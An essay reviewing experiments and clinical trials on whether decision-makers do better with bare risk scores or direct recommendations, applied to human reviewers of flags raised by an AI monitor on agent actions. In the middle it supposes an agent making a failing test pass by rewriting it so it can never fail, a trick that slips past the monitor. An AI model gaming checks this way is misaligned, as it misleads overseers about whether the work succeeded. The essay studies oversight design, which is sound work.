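Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, compared two ways of presenting an AI's output. They asked 30 pharmacists to check photographs of filled pill bottles against a reference image and accept or reject each one. They included enough of the AI's mistakes to cut its accuracy from 98% to 79%. Half the pharmacists saw the AI's assessment of features such as the pill's colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind that assessment.

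When the AI wrongly approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists with the chart rejected the bottle 83.3% of the time (25 of 30), compared with 76.7% (23 of 30) for those without the chart. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference amounts to two bottles in total. The chart also made pharmacists a little less willing to accept bottles that the AI had correctly approved (94.1% against 99.2%). Across all the trials with AI advice, pharmacists did slightly worse with the chart than without it.

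The timing of a recommendation may also matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 35 trauma clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with a display that summarised the patient's condition. Others had the same kind of summary followed by a risk prediction and recommendations. Three of the 12 recommendations that each clinician was due to see were deliberately wrong.

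The odds ratio for a correct decision, compared with no AI support, was 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) with the summary alone and 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) with recommendations added. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14).

The wrong recommendations did little visible damage, probably because they appeared only after the clinician had heard the whole case. By then, most clinicians had made up their minds. They kept 29 of the 31 correct answers they had reached before seeing a wrong recommendation, but changed only 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had reached before seeing a correct one. Showing recommendations late seems to have protected clinicians' judgement mainly by making the recommendations easy to ignore.

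A plain warning may do better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of light and dark cells with an AI's recommendations. In the first phase, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time erred on 13% of the samples where its recommendation was misleading. The rate was 20% for people told the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% for people told nothing. The warning had no apparent downside when the AI was right. This simple visual task is far from a medical decision, but the result suggests that a designer can reduce over-reliance without removing the recommendation.

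### When the direct recommendation did better

If instructions are what make errors contagious, then vaguer advice should be safer. Recent experiments with doctors have found cases where it wasn't.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, some with diagnoses from GPT-4. The model's errors were real, not planted. When it gave a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same one 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists matched the model's errors far more often with a list, even though a list formally leaves the choice to them. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, since doctors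 and models can make the same mistake independently.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly by adjusting fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases on which a real model often advised badly. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three to avoid. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

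Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a treatment with the panel's top rating 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider, 42.9% for those shown options to avoid and 47.1% for those given no advice. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8%. The single recommendation was clearly better than options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12), but no format was reliably better than no advice.

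The recommendation did pass on some errors. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when it was poor, they also tended to move to a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs, and this was often a good choice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let doctors give more attention to the patient. Vaguer advice also misled physicians. When it was to avoid good treatments, they chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5% without advice.

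The study undermines the general claim that less direct advice is safer, but it doesn't show that a recommendation beats a score-only display, because no group saw a risk score alone. The physicians also had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from in each case, so they could correct a bad recommendation without rejecting it outright. A hotline worker choosing between the police and medical help can't make a partial correction, and a flag reviewer who must allow, block or escalate an agent's action has only slightly more room to do so.

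## The view that the comparison fails when the reviewer knows nothing extra

Supporters and critics of recommendations both assume that the reviewer has something to add. The anaesthetists in Utrecht knew things that were not included in the model, and the usual reason for showing doctors a score alone is to let them use such information.

A flag reviewer may have no outside information. Suppose a monitor reads the full log of an AI agent's work, gives one action a 30% risk of being harmful, and sends the log to a reviewer who knows nothing else about the job. A score-only display leaves reviewers free to use outside information, but this reviewer has none. On this view, that freedom can only lead the reviewer to make mistakes, so trials on doctors are a poor guide to what the reviewer should see.

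The comparison is no better for recommendations. A doctor can improve on a recommendation, but a reviewer who knows nothing extra can at best follow it. The company could get the same result without the reviewer by having software apply the action threshold.

### Why discretion can't beat the threshold

Let X be the data that the model used, and let s be the probability that the case is bad given X. Let Z be whatever else the reviewer brings to the case, which could be a fact, a hunch or a bad mood. The argument assumes that Z makes no difference to the risk once X is known:

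P(bad | X, Z) = P(bad | X) = s.

With C as the cost of a needless action and M as the cost of a missed case, the action threshold t = C/(C + M) already picks the cheaper option at every value of s, whatever Z is. A reviewer who relies on Z will sometimes make the same choice, which gains nothing, and sometimes the opposite choice, which adds an expected cost of

(C + M) × |s − t|.

Over many cases, the reviewer can at best do as well as the threshold. Departing from it makes results slightly worse when the score is close to the threshold and much worse when the score is far away.

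If Z does carry information, the risk given both X and Z is a new number, r. Averaged over the possible values of Z, r equals s, but in a particular case it can fall on the other side of the threshold from s. Switching to the other action then saves (C + M) × |r − t|. Information that leaves the risk on the same side saves nothing. With a threshold of 25%, for example, learning that a risk is 40% rather than 60% doesn't change the decision.

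Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, make the same distinction between people who have information beyond the model's and people who don't. They expect automation to make the best decisions when people have no extra information. An organisation may still want a person involved for liability reasons, and must then get that person to trust the score. Hullman and colleagues add that people who argue for showing users a model's uncertainty often assume that the users know nothing extra, but rarely say so.

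### A score of 30%

Suppose a patient has a score of 30% and the costs are C = 1 and M = 3, so the threshold is 25%. Based on the score, the doctor should act.

The doctor then notices a sign that is four times likelier in patients who will stay well than in patients who will fall ill. The odds of illness were 3 to 7. Dividing them by four gives 3 to 28, which is a risk of 3/31, or about 10%. Not acting is now right. (The four-to-one ratio has to hold among patients who share the 30% score. If the model has already counted the sign, the risk is still 30%.)

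A reviewer who has the same score but not the sign makes an error by declining to act. The case may turn out fine, as 70% of such cases do, but acting was still the better choice on average.

Suppose 1,000 cases all score 30%, and 300 of them are bad. The sign appears in 280 of the 700 good cases and 30 of the 300 bad ones. A doctor who leaves those 310 patients alone does much better than one who treats everybody, while a reviewer who picks 310 cases on a hunch does worse.

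| Cases acted on | Needless actions | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| All except the 310 with the sign | 420 | 30 | 510 |
| All except 310 chosen on a hunch | 483 | 93 | 762 |

The further a score is above the threshold, the stronger the outside information must be to bring the risk down to it. At 30%, a sign that is 1.3 times as likely in patients who will stay well as in those who won't is enough. At 77%, the sign would have to be about ten times as likely.

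### Meehl's broken leg

The idea that one special fact can justify overriding a good formula goes back at least to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In Meehl's example, a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week, but no sensible person would still rely on it after learning that he had just broken his leg.

Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may include none, so the formula gives them no weight. But anyone who sees the man's cast knows, without a statistical study, that he is unlikely to go to the cinema. In a 1957 paper, Meehl asked what to do when a formula and a clinician disagree. He advised following the clinician if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise doing so very seldom.

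The case was a concession in a book whose evidence mostly favoured formulas. Psychologists were arguing about whether a trained clinician who studies a person predicts behaviour better than a formula does. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce Meehl's summary of the 16 to 20 studies then available. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl thought this was too little evidence for a sweeping conclusion, partly because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness. In a 1996 preface, he reported that clinicians had predicted better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies counted by then.

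One study in the book closely matches the case of a reviewer who knows nothing extra. Skilled readers of case files rated several features of each client from a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. The same readers' own predictions from the same interviews had no validity. The readers were good at noticing things but combined them badly. This suggests having reviewers record what they notice and letting the model combine it, which neither display provides for.

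The formal argument shows only that a person with outside information can beat the threshold, and in another study people with such information predicted no better than an equation. Sarbin compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those two numbers as well as personality and interest tests, a long form the student had filled in, and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's.

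### Different information and different errors

The formal argument assumes that s is the true probability given X, but calibration doesn't guarantee this. For example, a doctor who glanced at the chart could predict outcomes better than a calibrated model that gives every patient the same average risk, even without knowing any fact missing from the data.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, note that an expert can add to a model's prediction by having information that isn't in the model's data, by applying a rule that no model of the kind in use can express, or both. Suppose an agent makes a failing software test pass by rewriting it so that it can never fail. The monitor has the whole file but doesn't detect the trick, and gives the change a risk score of 30%, the same as it gives many harmless changes. A good programmer sees the problem at once.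 The programmer has no extra information but makes different errors from the monitor.

Alur and colleagues explain the difference with chest X-rays. If a physician can tell which of two patients with identical X-rays has a collapsed lung, the physician must know something that isn't in the picture. If the X-rays differ but no model of a given type can distinguish them, the physician may just be better at reading them. The paper's method sorts cases into groups within which no such model has much predictive power, then checks whether human judgement still predicts the outcome within those groups. On average, people did not outperform the algorithms in the X-ray task, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

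A company could test its flag reviewers in a similar way, using old flags whose outcomes it now knows. Comparing the reviewers' overall accuracy with the monitor's would not be enough, because an expert can do substantially worse than an algorithm and still know something that no algorithm could extract from the same data (*Auditing for Human Expertise*, 2023). If the experts turn out to add nothing, the paper suggests considering full automation, or at least giving them less freedom to override the algorithm.

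A reviewer who makes different errors from the monitor helps only if someone knows which of them to believe when they disagree. Suppose each assesses the same 100 outputs, giving 50 an 80% risk of being bad and the other 50 a 30% risk. They agree on 80% for 40 outputs, all of which are bad, and on 30% for another 40, of which 15 are bad. They disagree about the last 20, with each giving the higher risk to ten, and all 20 are fine.

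Both are perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 50 outputs that each puts at 80% are bad, as are 15 of the 50 that each puts at 30%. If each calls an output bad when its estimated risk is above 50%, each is right 75 times out of 100. Averaging their estimates gives 55% for the 20 disputed outputs. Under the same rule, the pair would call all 20 bad and be right only 65 times, which is worse than either alone. If they had known from past cases that disputed outputs are usually fine, they could have called those 20 fine and been right 85 times.

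Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. They consider fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer, where both kinds of mistake count equally. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will do worse than the least accurate party in some situations. Avoiding this requires either learning from records how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related, or having some assurance that the predictions are independent.

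The theorem has one exception, much like Meehl's broken leg. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is always safe to follow that party. Even 95% isn't enough, because the two parties may disagree in just the cases where the 95% is wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. This would suit the programmer who spots the rigged test, but not a reviewer who merely feels sure, because feeling sure doesn't make the reviewer calibrated at 100%.

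### Going to find out

A reviewer who starts with no outside information can often get some. A lawyer checking a draft can look up the cases it cites, and a flag reviewer can run the agent's code or ask the user whether they wanted the file deleted. Hullman and colleagues treat gathering more evidence as another action the reviewer can choose, with its own downside.

Across the 1,000 cases, the sign lowers the total loss from 700 to 510, or by 0.19 per case. Looking for it is therefore worthwhile if each look adds less than about a fifth of the loss from a needless action. It is most often worthwhile near the threshold, where modest evidence can change the decision.

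This seems to me the best reply to the argument, and it also favors the bare score. Hullman and colleagues note that signs of uncertainty can prompt people to gather evidence. A reviewer who sees "30%" has more reason to wonder what would settle the matter than one who sees "block".

But a reviewer who has to clear hundreds of flags a day may have no time to investigate any of them, and then the formal argument applies. Some checks are also simple enough for a company to automate and include in the monitor's score, in which case the reviewer adds no information by repeating them.

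### Values and bad calibration

So far, C and M have been fixed. But if someone knows that a needless action would be three times as harmful in this case, then C = M = 3, the threshold is 50%, and leaving a 30% risk alone is correct, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. For example, blocking an agent's change might delay the repair of a hospital's booking system.

Hullman and colleagues observe that a calibrated number lets people who weigh the two mistakes differently make the trade-off for themselves. It is less clear that a flag reviewer should apply their own weights. A patient has a claim to decide which risks to take with their own body, but a reviewer acts for a company and its users. If five reviewers use five different thresholds, what happens to an output depends on who reviews it. The case for discretion is stronger when the reviewer knows the consequences of a delay than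 when they are simply more cautious than their colleagues.

The score itself may also be wrong. Before Kappen and colleagues refitted the Utrecht model, it would put one patient's odds of sickness at four times another's when the true ratio was about 2.2. If only 15% of the cases that a monitor scores at 30% are bad, a reviewer who acts only when the risk is above 25% would be right to override the score in every one of those cases.

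A reviewer needs to know the outcomes of past cases to notice that a score is badly calibrated. In 20 cases, the difference between 30% and 15% is only three bad cases, six instead of three, which could easily be luck. In 200 cases, the gap grows to 60 against 30 and is unlikely to be luck. A busy reviewer of flagged actions reaches 200 cases quickly, but may never learn which actions were harmful. If their only evidence is their own reading of the log, they can't tell a badly calibrated monitor from their own mistakes. If outcomes are available, the company can use them to recalibrate the score for everybody, which is better than relying on each reviewer to make a private correction.

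### When the missing context is nowhere on the screen

People who say that a reviewer "lacks context" may mean either of two situations, and the remedies are different.

In one case, the monitor has context that the reviewer lacks. Say an agent deletes a folder. The monitor has the whole log, including a message from two hours earlier in which the user asked for the deletion, so it gives the action a low risk score. The reviewer sees only a two-line summary that mentions the deletion but not the request, so blocking it would feel like catching an error that the monitor had missed. Showing the user's message beside the score can fix this. A recommendation to allow the deletion would also help, because it takes the message into account even if the reviewer never sees it.

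Sometimes neither the monitor nor the reviewer has the context needed to judge an action. For example, deleting a folder may be harmless if it has a backup and disastrous if it doesn't, and the log may not record backups. The monitor's risk score of 30% is then an average over folders with and without backups. Showing the reviewer the entire log won't help, and neither will a recommendation.

Hullman and colleagues make this precise by asking how well an ideal decision-maker could do with a given signal, since no real person can do better on average with it. For someone who knows only that a case scores 30%, with C = 1 and M = 3, the lowest possible expected cost is 0.7. A clearer chart or a firmer instruction may bring a confused reviewer closer to 0.7, but cannot take anyone who has only the score below it. The doctor averaged 0.51 because of the sign, not the design of the screen.

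A display can at least list the facts the score leaves out, so that a reviewer who has time knows to ask about a backup, but someone still has to check whether there is one.

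## Whether the recommendation made the difference in other clinical trials

In Utrecht, patients did better only when a recommendation came with the risk score. If this holds in other trials, software that recommends an action should succeed more often than software that only describes the patient.

### Reviews of many trials

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) found that recommending an action, instead of only assessing the patient, independently predicted whether a system improved practice (P = 0.0187). The review covered 70 studies from randomised trials published up to 2003, and the systems significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials. It tested 15 features that earlier writers had thought important. Three others also independently predicted success: showing the advice automatically as part of the doctor's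 normal work, which was the strongest predictor (P < 0.00001), giving the advice when and where the doctor decides (P = 0.0263), and using a computer (P = 0.0294). Each P value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong if the feature made no difference.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 (94%) improved practice. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, count 71 comparisons in the review's data, 23 of them failures, which leaves about 18 successes among the other 39 (46%). The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much the recommendations contributed, because the 32 systems also had the other three features.

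A deeper problem with comparing trials is that each one randomized which doctors or patients got the software, but not whether the software made recommendations. Designers chose that, and they may have added recommendations mostly where the right action was already clear.

Suppose that software improves vaccination in 80% of trials and the care of chronic illness in 40%, whether or not it gives a recommendation. If 30 of 40 systems with recommendations deal with vaccination and the rest with chronic illness, 28 of the 40 will succeed, or 70%. If only 5 of 20 systems without recommendations deal with vaccination and the rest with chronic illness, 10 of the 20 will succeed, or 50%. Recommendations would seem to add 20 percentage points to the success rate, but the whole difference would come from the type of care. A trial that randomly gave doctors the same software with or without a recommendation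 would avoid this problem, because both groups would be doing the same kind of work.

The early review also tested 15 features on very few failures. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 25% chance of at least one P value as low as 0.0187. Roshanov and colleagues estimate that testing 15 features reliably would have taken about 460 trials.

Their own analysis used 162 trials and started with only six features. Neither recommendations nor automatic advice, the strongest predictor in 2005, predicted success. But this is weak evidence against recommendations, because the analysis only included systems that gave advice to professionals and left out those that only summarised patient information, so there can't have been many bare scores to compare.

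*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of the improvement across 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients, instead of counting successes. On average, the software raised the share of patients who got the desired care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39% to about 45%. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

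Kwan and colleagues compared 98 trials of systems that made a recommendation with 24 trials of systems that did not, and estimated a difference of 0 points in their effects, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 4.5. That interval is wide given that the average system added only 5.8 points. The review also covered only tools designed to increase some recommended kind of care, so even the systems without an explicit recommendation were meant to encourage a particular action. For example, a pop-up showing that a patient's last tetanus jab was 15 years ago recommends nothing, but most doctors would infer that another may be due, whereas a 30% risk of sickness does not suggest a particular action.

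The most relevant review, *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018), included only trials that directly compared two versions of a system. It found 66 such trials of various features, but very few tested recommendations. In the main analysis, one study found that adding recommendations lowered the share of patients who got the recommended care by 0.4 percentage points. A secondary analysis, also of one study, found a 1.0-point increase, and the only result for patients' health was a change of −0.7 points. Van de Velde and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate, which seems generous for so few studies. They also note that two earlier reviews, which compared results across trials, had disagreed about recommendations.

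The two methods gave very different results for a related feature, requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding the advice. Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of success were 11 times higher for systems with this requirement, with an interval from 2 to 64, and Kwan and colleagues found an extra 4.8 points of improvement. But in the direct comparisons that Van de Velde and colleagues collected, requiring a response changed the share of patients who got the recommended care by 0.1 points in one study and by a median of −2.0 points in three others. Those studies were of low certainty, but they found much less benefit than the elevenfold figure would lead readers to expect.

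In a newer review, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) examined whether doctors use the software at all and which features go with greater use. According to Healthcare Economist, average use was 34%, though only 12% of otherwise suitable studies had reported it. Such low use would limit how much the wording of the advice could matter. Checking beforehand that the software would have good enough patient data and dealing with whatever else stopped doctors from changing their behaviour both predicted greater use, but providing a recommendation did not.

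The link found in 2005 has not held up well in later reviews. Those reviews don't show that recommendations are useless, however, and they include few displays like the one in Utrecht, where doctors saw a probability and had to choose among several treatments.

### Three heart failure trials at Yale

Researchers at Yale tested both kinds of display on doctors treating heart failure. The trials took place in the same health system at around the same time, so they are easier to compare than the trials in the reviews.

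REVEAL-HF tested a risk score on 3,124 hospital patients. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that doctors in the alert group saw the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year and a category from "very low" (under 5%) to "very high" (over 50%). The alert appeared while they worked in the patient's record. They could mark the estimate as appropriate, too high or too low, or say they were not sure.

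The alert made no difference. In the year that followed, 38.9% of patients in the alert group died or returned to hospital early, compared with 39.3% under usual care. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.8 percentage points lower in the alert group to 3.0 points higher. The alert also did not lead doctors to prescribe more heart failure drugs at discharge, fit more defibrillators or refer more patients to palliative care.

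The model separated high-risk from low-risk patients slightly better than the Utrecht model did (74% on the same measure, compared with 68%), so poor accuracy does not obviously explain the result. But about 94% of patients had a predicted risk below 30%, and for most of them it was below 15%. Most alerts therefore showed that the patient would probably survive the year, which gave doctors little reason to change anything.

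The trial may not have tested a score alone. Its registration, in Veeva's *Risk Evaluation and Its Impact on Clinical Decision Making and Outcomes*, describes a plan to show the prognosis "along with links to guidelines". AJMC's account of the finished trial mentions the score and the category but no links. Even with links, the alert would have been a score-only display, because a general guideline doesn't recommend an action for a particular patient. If the links were shown, though, the result is also evidence that adding guidelines to a score isn't enough.

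Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, told MDedge that the results cast doubt on the idea that accurate prognoses alone improve decisions. Ahmad also accepted that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to such alerts.

PROMPT-HF tested recommendations in outpatient clinics. According to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial*, an alert appeared when a clinician opened the ordering screen. It listed the four classes of drug that guidelines advise for patients whose hearts pump weakly, highlighted those the patient wasn't taking, and linked to a set of ready-made orders. It also showed the patient's blood pressure, kidney function and other facts relevant to the choice.

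Researchers randomly assigned 100 clinicians, with 1,310 patients between them, to see the alert or not. Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had started at least one new class of drug, compared with 18.7% in the other group. This amounts to one extra patient for every 14 alerts, but about three quarters of patients in the alert group still started no new class. Hospital admissions and emergency visits did not differ between the groups, though 30 days is a short time for these drugs to affect either.

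Put side by side, REVEAL-HF and PROMPT-HF look like Utrecht again. The score did nothing and the recommendation worked.

The third trial, PROMPT-AHF, does not fit this pattern. It gave doctors treating 1,012 hospital patients the same kind of recommendation, also with a link to orders. The American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* reports that 34% of patients in each group, with and without the alert, left hospital on more classes of drug than before. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.12. However, prescriptions of one class, the mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, rose by about half.

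Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the different results of the two PROMPT trials. The outpatient risk ratio of 1.41 was 1.5 times the inpatient one, with a rough interval from 1.0 to 2.1. The setting seems to have mattered. Hospital doctors were already changing drugs for a third of these patients without help. They may also have had good reasons to leave the other patients to their usual doctors, since people just admitted with heart failure are often unstable, but the trial did not test this.

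Neither hospital trial produced the intended change, although one showed a score and the other a recommendation. The outpatient trial, which also showed a recommendation, succeeded. In these three trials, the setting explains the results at least as much as whether the display was a score or a recommendation.

The trials also enrolled different kinds of patients. PROMPT-HF accepted only patients who were missing at least one class of drug, and *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*, a 2026 review, describes the patients in PROMPT-AHF in the same way, so there was always a drug to recommend. In REVEAL-HF, only about 23% of patients had the weakly pumping kind of heart failure for which guidelines advise all four classes. For many of the others, even a doctor who took the score seriously may have had no clear next step.

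Even for patients who needed the drugs, clinicians did not need the score to decide, because guidelines advise these drugs whether the patient's risk of dying within a year is 8% or 28%. In the threshold formula, nearly every eligible patient is above the action threshold, so learning the exact risk doesn't change the decision. The Utrecht model, by contrast, predicted something that should affect how many drugs a patient receives.

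PROMPT-HF also made the recommended action easy to carry out. Kwan and colleagues found that systems improved the recommended care by an extra 4.4 points (0.9 to 7.9) when doctors could order it through them. This is also a comparison between trials, but it is consistent with PROMPT-HF's result. PROMPT-AHF had the same ordering link and failed, so convenience can't be the full explanation either.

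PROMPT-HF randomised clinicians, as the Utrecht trial had, while the two hospital trials randomised patients. A doctor in those trials could therefore remember an alert's advice when treating a patient without one, which would make the alert look less effective than it was.

None of the three trials compared a score alone with the same score plus a recommendation. The PROMPT alerts contained no risk score.

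### The same content, delivered differently

A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee clearly showed that the way a message reaches the doctor can matter more than what it contains. Its model estimated the risk that a patient visiting a neurology clinic would attempt suicide within 30 days. When the risk was 2% or more, the software prompted the clinician to assess the patient. By the threshold formula, acting at 2% means treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as a needless assessment.

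For a random half of these visits, the prompt opened in a window that interrupted the clinician. For the other half, the words "Elevated Suicide Risk Score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's details, and hovering over those words brought up the same prompt. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the interruption (121 of 289) and 4% of visits without it (12 of 307).

Some of that gap came from clinicians who clicked that they would do an assessment but recorded none. This happened in 58 of the 121 cases where they decided to assess after an interruption. The researchers read the notes from every visit and found a recorded assessment in 22% of visits with the interruption and 4% without. Interrupting clinicians still produced about six times as many recorded assessments, with the same model and the same suggested action. The version without the interruption may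 have had no effect, since clinicians had recorded assessments in 7.7% of comparable visits a year earlier.

The trial can't show whether the assessments prevented harm, because the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the 30 days after the visits.

An effect this large complicates any comparison between displays. If a recommendation opens in a window and a score appears in a corner of the screen, researchers could easily attribute the window's effect to the recommendation.

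Forceful delivery also has drawbacks. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors about a dangerous interaction between the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic. To override it, doctors had to confirm one particular diagnosis or phone the pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them instead. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. And if every alert interrupts, people stop reading them. Roshanov and colleagues cite estimates that doctors override as many as 96% of alerts.

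Designers can also choose who gets the message. Hospitals use deterioration scores to find patients on ordinary wards who may soon need intensive care or die. In St Louis, Bailey and colleagues (2013) sent alerts based on such a score to the nurse in charge of the ward. The alerts identified patients in real danger, but alerting the nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef and colleagues (2014) then sent alerts to the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. Deaths and transfers again stayed about the same, though patients went home sooner.

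Escobar and colleagues (2020) had more success in a group of Californian hospitals, where nurses at a remote centre screened the alerts and contacted the local response team when a patient needed attention. Patients who reached the alert level were less likely to die than those at hospitals that did not yet have the system. The hospitals adopted it in stages and not at random, so other improvements may have helped. The remote nurses also read each patient's record before passing on an alert, so they could discard false alarms before anyone on the ward saw them.

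### Scores that worked without a recommendation

The CONCERN trial is the strongest evidence that a score can help without a recommended action. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which randomised 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States. In half of them, every nurse and doctor saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, showing the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. The icon did not interrupt anyone.

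In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), staff could double-click the icon to open a screen showing the factors behind the score, its course over up to 72 hours, and how the patient compared with others in the hospital. Staff had training in what the score meant. The screen included no recommended actions, and the hospitals kept their existing procedures for patients who get worse.

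The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78), meaning that at any given time, patients in units with the score were about 36% less likely to die. They also had shorter stays. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which suggests that staff acted on the score.

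That is a surprising result for a coloured icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths calls for some caution. Their analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so someone who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Because the score led to more transfers, it could have lowered the death count somewhat without saving anyone. The group without the score also had more intensive care units, 12 compared with 9. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, but a simple comparison of the two death rates leaves out that adjustment.

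A trial in Taiwan found a smaller benefit from a warning. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate patients' risk of death. It sent doctors a warning when a patient's risk was above the 95th percentile for a reference population. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the warning group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk recordings, as would be expected if the warnings caused it, and these patients also got more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

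So a recommendation isn't always necessary. The harder question is why these scores worked when those in Utrecht and REVEAL-HF did not.

One likely reason is that these scores gave clinicians new information. An anaesthetist could already see most of what went into the Utrecht score, such as the patient's age and the type of operation. The CONCERN model works from nurses' behaviour, for example when a nurse checks a patient's vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires it every six. The nurse knows why, but the doctor may not know that anyone is worried. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system makes "nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". The score therefore gave the nurses' outside information to people who lacked it. The Taiwanese model may likewise have found signs in the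 recording that doctors would have missed.

The other likely reason is that the response was obvious. Staff should check on a patient who may die within a day, and hospitals already have procedures for what happens next. There is no such obvious response to a 40% risk of nausea or a 12% risk of death within a year. A flag reviewer whose company has set out what to do at each level of risk is more like the staff on those wards than the anaesthetists in Utrecht.

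This explanation came after the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. The alerts in St Louis concerned equally urgent dangers and went to people who knew how to respond, yet they did not reduce deaths.

*Effect of discussing personalized estimates of diabetes risk for people with prediabetes* reports that 19.5% of patients who discussed their personal risk with their doctor developed diabetes within three years, compared with 27.6% of similar patients under usual care (P = 0.042). Prediabetes is raised blood sugar that often leads to type 2 diabetes. The result can be misread as another success for a score shown on its own, but these patients also talked about their score with a doctor.

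But the doctors had more than a risk score. *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the tool also estimated how much the patient would benefit from an intensive lifestyle programme or from the drug metformin. Nurses ran it before the visit and shared the results at a morning meeting. The display did not recommend a treatment, but it showed how much treatment was likely to help the patient, which was one of the things the Utrecht doctors had to work out for themselves.

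Doctors seem to have used the tool well. Before they had it, they had referred nobody to the local lifestyle programme and prescribed metformin to fewer than 5% of these patients. Afterwards, 74% of high-risk patients got one or the other, compared with 19% of those at intermediate risk and 8% of those at low risk. Doctors using this tool focused much more on high-risk patients than doctors using the Utrecht score did.

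The fall in diabetes is less certain. The researchers did not randomise anyone, but matched patients who had a recorded discussion of their risk with patients at other practices in the same health system. People who turn up and talk about their risk may be more willing to change their habits than people who don't. The practice that used the tool was also already performing well, and it had trained its staff and reorganised their work at the same time.

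The study still suggests a display that none of the randomised trials tested, which would show the risk and the likely effect of each action and let the person choose. It would do much of the arithmetic for an anaesthetist, who could still use what they know about the patient when deciding.

### The trials side by side

In the table, the comparison is with usual care unless the row states otherwise.

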